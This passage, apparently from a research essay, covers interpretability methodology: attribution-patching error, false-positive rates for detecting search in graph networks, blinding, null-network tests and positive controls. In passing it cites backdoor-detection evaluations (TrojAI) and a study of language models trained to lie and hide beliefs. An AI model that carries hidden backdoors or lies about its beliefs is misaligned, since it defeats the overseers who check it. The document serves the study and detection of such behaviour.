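Attribution patching instead uses the slope of *M* at *a*, which gives the estimate ∇*M*(*a*) · δ. The true effect equals this estimate plus ½ δᵀ*H*δ and a smaller remainder, where *H* contains the second derivatives of *M*, its curvature. For example, if *M*(*a*) = *a*² and the activation changes from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is 0 although the true effect is 1. Adding the curvature term gives the exact effect here.

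Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged across combinations from 7.4% to 68.7% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 on the name task, one attention head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left this head out of the circuit.

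Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, not from curvature at the component itself. Zhang and Wang therefore computed the curvature through the whole network. This moved the misplaced head up to 12th and reduced the average error in all but one of the 14 cases. In the exception, a Pythia model on the name task, the change in activation was too large for a single correction, and the error rose from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18.0%.

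More accurate attribution scores don't make a report of search more likely to be true. Suppose the network that reads only edges at the start and goal adds up one number for each of S→A, S→B and C→G. The sum is linear, so attribution patching measures all three effects exactly. Two of the three edges still lie on the path, but a report of search based on that overlap would be false.

An inaccurate estimate could instead give A→C a high score in the same network, and the trace would show the complete route. Real patching would show that A→C has no effect, so the researcher could attribute the error to the approximation. When a negative control produces a false report of search, the experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement with real patching before deciding what went wrong. Small graph networks usually require little enough compute to do this for every component. Saparov and colleagues'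 path-merging method, for instance, already changes the attention weights directly.

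## Estimating a false-positive rate for search detection

Measuring a false-positive rate requires running one fixed method on many networks that do not search and counting how often it detects search. A limited literature search in October 2026 (seven queries) found no study that did this. The closest results measure other kinds of error.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 synthetic transformers with known circuits, so its researchers could count every false connection. Three circuit-finding methods added 0.44, 0.54 and 0.85 false connections per network on average, and missed considerably more real ones. But a researcher could still mistake a lookup table for a search, even in a circuit with no false connections.

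*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) tested two methods for deciding whether an image classifier relies on a concept, such as a colour or texture. The negative controls were image classes that appeared unrelated to the concept. One method gave no false positives, and the other gave one at every layer tested. The paper also considers using an untrained network, where the right answer is certain, but warns that a low false-positive rate on an untrained network may not carry over to trained ones. The same warning applies to the single untrained network in the path-merging study.

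### Fixing the rule in advance

To estimate a false-positive rate for search detection, an experimenter should start with a rule that turns a method's measurements into one yes or no per network. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has such a rule for language models. A model counts as planning if its activations encode a later token and that encoding influences the tokens leading up to that token. By this standard, Gemma-2-2B planned on some coding tasks and improvised on others, so the rule can return a negative. But nobody knew beforehand which tasks involved planning, so the negatives don't provide an error rate.

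For route-finding, the rule could, for example, count a network as searching if a linear probe for reachability is right about both graphs in at least 90% of edge-swapped pairs, and if patching that information changes the first step as predicted in at least 80% of trials. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the experimenter should set them on practice networks and then keep them fixed. The rule also has to cover unclear results, because dropping them afterwards could lower the estimated false-positive rate.

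*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how much freedom experimenters have otherwise. It lists eight choices researchers make when looking for a circuit, including how to disable a component, which altered inputs to use and how large the circuit may be. Two reasonable options for each would give 2⁸ = 256 versions of the method. The circuits changed with these choices but were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability score of 0.27, against 0.42). With 256 versions to choose from, an experimenter could probably find one that happened to give few false positives.

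### Matching networks on accuracy

The experimenter next trains several networks of each non-searching kind. These could include networks trained on shuffled answers, networks that memorize true answers, and networks that learn the degree rule because it always works on their training graphs. The experimenter also trains searching networks with the same architecture and input format.

If the searching networks answer 99% of questions correctly and the controls answer 60%, a method could separate them perfectly by detecting accuracy instead of search. To prevent this, the experimenter can test each control on questions it answers correctly and test the searching networks on the same questions. These would be training questions for a memorizing network, and graphs where the rule works for a degree-rule network.

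A stronger reply to the objection is to vary accuracy and search separately:

| | Mostly right on the test graphs | Mostly wrong on the test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Composes edges | Searching network, within its range | Searching network, on routes too long for it |
| Does not compose edges | Degree-rule network, where the rule works | Degree-rule network, on graphs that defeat the rule |

A method that detects search should give the same result across each row. If its results vary by column instead, it is detecting accuracy. The path-merging method has passed part of this test, because it still found merging in 88% of inputs where its network was mostly wrong. Nobody has run it on the bottom row.

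Networks with equal accuracy may differ in confidence. For example, a network with larger scores may more easily pass Saparov and colleagues' fixed threshold of 0.4. The experimenter should therefore match networks on the gap between their best and second-best answers as well as on accuracy.

Filtering the training graphs, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, already gives pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained on filtered graphs and the other on unfiltered graphs. However, the network trained on unfiltered graphs probably composes some edges.

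### Running the whole method blind

Blinding keeps the people who run the method from knowing which networks search. One team trains the networks and gives them coded names, and another applies the rule and submits its answers before seeing the key. The second team also shouldn't know how many networks search, or it could adjust its answers to match that number.

TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, worked similarly. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), evaluators withheld the test data from developers and ran the detectors they submitted as packaged software. Clean models often caused false positives because they had learned spurious correlations that resembled a backdoor. The false positives sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training the clean models had received, so controls all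 trained the same way might have missed part of the problem.

Blinding raises a difficulty specific to search. An analyst could run a network on two separate cliques, see it report that they are connected, and conclude without looking inside that it counts degrees. This identifies the network but doesn't test probes, patching or attribution. The analysts should therefore use only an agreed set of graphs on which the two kinds of network behave alike.

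Every control also has to go through the whole analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that a control which skips the selection steps will underestimate the error. If the method chooses the best of six layers in a searching network, for example, it must also choose the best of six in a control.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a direction in the language model Llama-3.2-3B that was associated with a cue and had a substantial effect, even when compared with random directions of similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels with the same procedure reproduced most of that effect. The random directions had not been fitted, so comparing against them couldn't show how much of an effect fitting alone can produce.

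### Counting networks instead of inputs

If a probe mistakes a network's degree counts for distances, it will probably do so on most graphs, because the network's weights stay the same from graph to graph. Testing 2,000 graphs instead of 200 makes the result for that network more precise but provides very little information about other networks. The false-positive rate is a share of networks, so each network counts once, however many graphs it is tested on.

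Statistics over inputs are still useful for deciding whether one network passes the rule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides guarantees for patching scores that remain valid even if researchers adapt the test as results come in. Each guarantee covers an average over stated inputs and interventions, and doesn't extend to other networks.

If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent networks is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

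*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Non-searching networks, all with negative results | Upper bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One control network with no false positives therefore rules out almost no false-positive rates, however many inputs it receives. A single false positive among 59 networks would raise the upper bound from 5% to about 8%, and the experimenter would need 93 networks with only that one false positive to bring it back to 5%.

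The formula also assumes that the networks are independent draws from one population. Fifty networks with shuffled answers and nine that count degrees make 59, but they don't support a 5% bound for degree counting, because nine clean networks only give a bound of 28%. The experimenter should report each kind separately, and would need 59 of each to bring every bound down to 5%. That is feasible for small graph networks, but probably not for large language models.

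### Looking in many places

An analyst who tests six layers for eight quantities runs 48 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues use when they test many connections in a circuit. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 48 would need a p-value of about 0.001 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% even if the tests are related, but it also makes weaker effects easier to miss.

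The count of networks doesn't need this correction. If the rule is to report search when any of the 48 tests is positive, the experimenter applies that same rule to every control, so the measured rate already includes the extra false alarms. The correction is useful earlier, when choosing a rule that might perform well.

### What a positive report is worth

A researcher with a positive result wants to know how likely the network is to search. That depends on how common searching networks are, as well as on the method's error rates. If a share *π* of networks search, the method detects a share *s* of those, and its false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of positive reports that are right is

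*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 networks search and the method finds 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 20%, it also reports search in 180 of the other 900, so only 90 of its 270 positive reports (33%) are right. At 5%, it makes 45 false reports, and 67% of its positive reports are right.

Ten clean controls establish little, because they are compatible with a false-positive rate of 26%, at which only 28% of positive reports would be right. The 10% share of searching networks is an assumption, and nobody seems to know the real share for any class of trained networks. Researchers can avoid this assumption by reporting *s*/*f*, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of search. In this example, the ratio is 4.5 at a false-positive rate of 20% and 18 at 5%.

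The false discovery rate is the share of positive reports that are wrong. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a way to keep it below 10%, on average, among 129 features linked to a task. The paper counts a feature as false if it has no real relation to the task's labels. A feature that encodes the goal's identity would count as real even in a lookup table, so this guarantee doesn't limit false reports of search.

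### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, published in December 2025 and later revised, asks why so many methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. It distinguishes four sources of failure:

- estimation error, from too little data
- misspecification, when none of the permitted explanations fits
- non-identifiability, when several incompatible explanations fit equally well
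- a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims

It regards non-identifiability as the common root. Its remedy is to treat an explanation as something researchers estimate from data, as they would estimate the effect of a drug. They have to state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they score errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

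*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*q*(network), *Sₑ*(*q*))],

where *q* is a question about the network, *Sₑ*(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the difference. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. Otherwise researchers should report all the tied explanations.

For example, suppose a network answers all 14 rows for the seven-edge graph correctly. With those rows as the questions, "it searches" and "it uses a table" both have an error of 0, while "it uses the degree rule" has an error of 4/14, or 29%. The rows rule out the degree rule but leave the other two tied. Removing questions can't break the tie, because both explanations fit every question. The earlier edge swap does break it, because only a network that searches would change its answer for the route from S to G.

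*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers five rival views. Some researchers expect better methods to fix these failures, but the paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity, were statistical remedies introduced case by case. Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which doesn't help when two are equally simple. Others treat explanations as descriptive statistics without causal content, but many claims in the field are about interventions. Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness, but a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no comparison with a null.

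The reply to the first view seems the weakest. Statistics can show that search and a table fit the data equally well, but somebody still has to think of the better experiment, which is to swap the edges.

### A test against null networks

The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the argument into a test. A researcher applies the method to the network of interest and gets a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then builds *B* null networks, which lack the mechanism in question, and runs the same method on each. The p-value is

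*p* = (1 + number of null networks scoring at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the network of interest among the nulls. If it is no different from them, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the *B* + 1 scores, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any *B*, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100.

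This test found no significant difference, at any layer, between BERT and its 100 random copies on film reviews. The researchers had trained linear probes on each layer's average activations for 1,000 reviews. At the 5% level, the result means that at least five of the 100 copies scored as high as BERT at each layer. But BERT's advantage grew in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

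To reach 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for 48 places, the p-value has to be 1/960 or lower, which takes at least 959 null networks. If *T* is instead each network's highest score across all 48 places, 19 null networks are enough, provided the scores are on a comparable scale.

The paper lists several kinds of null, and each tests something different:

| Null | What stays the same | What beating it suggests |
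|---|---|---|
| All weights randomized | Architecture and input | Training matters |
| One block of layers randomized | The rest of the trained network | Training of that block matters |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Particular neurons or directions matter |
| Labels shuffled | Activations and label frequencies | The activations are related to the labels |
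| Task-preserving control | Performance on the task | More than correct answers is involved |
| Partially trained checkpoint | Architecture and early training | Later training added something |

Rotating the network's activations doesn't test a linear probe, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match. Shuffling the probe's labels doesn't change the network, which may still have learned the right answers. A partially trained checkpoint may already contain part of a search circuit, so the result is ambiguous if a detector scores no higher on the fully trained network. Memorizing and heuristic-only networks are best classed as task-preserving controls.

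A test at the 5% level can still pass up to 5% of random networks, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly overstates its case when it claims that no dead salmon can remain once the nulls include full randomization of the weights. More importantly for search, the 5% limit applies only to networks like the nulls. A degree-counting network isn't a draw from the random networks, so it could score higher than all of them every time. A method with a 5% false-positive rate on random networks could therefore have a rate near 100% on heuristic ones.

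Using 20 degree-counting networks as the nulls would control the error for that kind of network, but not for networks that memorize. The two approaches work well together, with one set of controls to set the threshold and a second, untouched set to measure the false-positive rate.

### Why positive controls are needed

A method that never reports search has a false-positive rate of zero, so the experimenter also has to run the method on networks that do search, under the same blind conditions, and report the share in which it detects search. If it detects search in ten out of ten such networks, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%.

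A positive control can also show that a measurement is uninformative at a particular token position. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how far directions in a language model's activations lie within a small subspace linked to moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557, so a low score there can't show that a direction has no moral content. Random directions overlap heavily with the subspace because the activations at that position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions.

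Networks with hand-written circuits are convenient positive controls because we know their algorithm for certain, but they may be too easy to detect. For example, only the synthetic circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't study how often two of those tests miss a real departure from the ideal. For search, trained networks that handle long routes on heuristic-resistant graphs would give a more realistic detection rate.

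### Whether the rate carries over to large models

A false-positive rate measured on small graphs may not hold for a large language model, which has more components to search through and has learned many more heuristics. There is some evidence that error rates change between models, since Heap and colleagues' feature scores separated trained from random transformers better in their smallest model than in their largest.

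The threshold for a given false-positive rate also differs between model families. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's tests, only 5% of random directions scored above 0.36 in Llama-3.1-8B. The equivalent threshold was 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variation in the activations. Applying the Llama threshold to Qwen would produce many false positives. These results come from one research programme and a few models.

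The false-positive rate on small graphs is still useful, mainly when it is high. If a method often mistakes degree counting for search in a six-layer network, there is little reason to trust it on a larger one, where its answers are harder to check. A low rate only justifies testing the method again at a larger scale, with new controls.

Controls built from pretrained language models will be harder to make. Such a model can probably already join a few edges, so training it on shuffled routes might add a lookup table without removing its ability to search. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found a similar problem in lie detection. Models trained to lie often didn't hold the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, which made both positive and negative results from earlier work hard to interpret. Cooney et al. therefore built 13 models and verified the hidden beliefs in each. Language-model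 controls for search detection would need similar verification, for example by swapping edges in the prompt and checking that the control still gives its stored answer.
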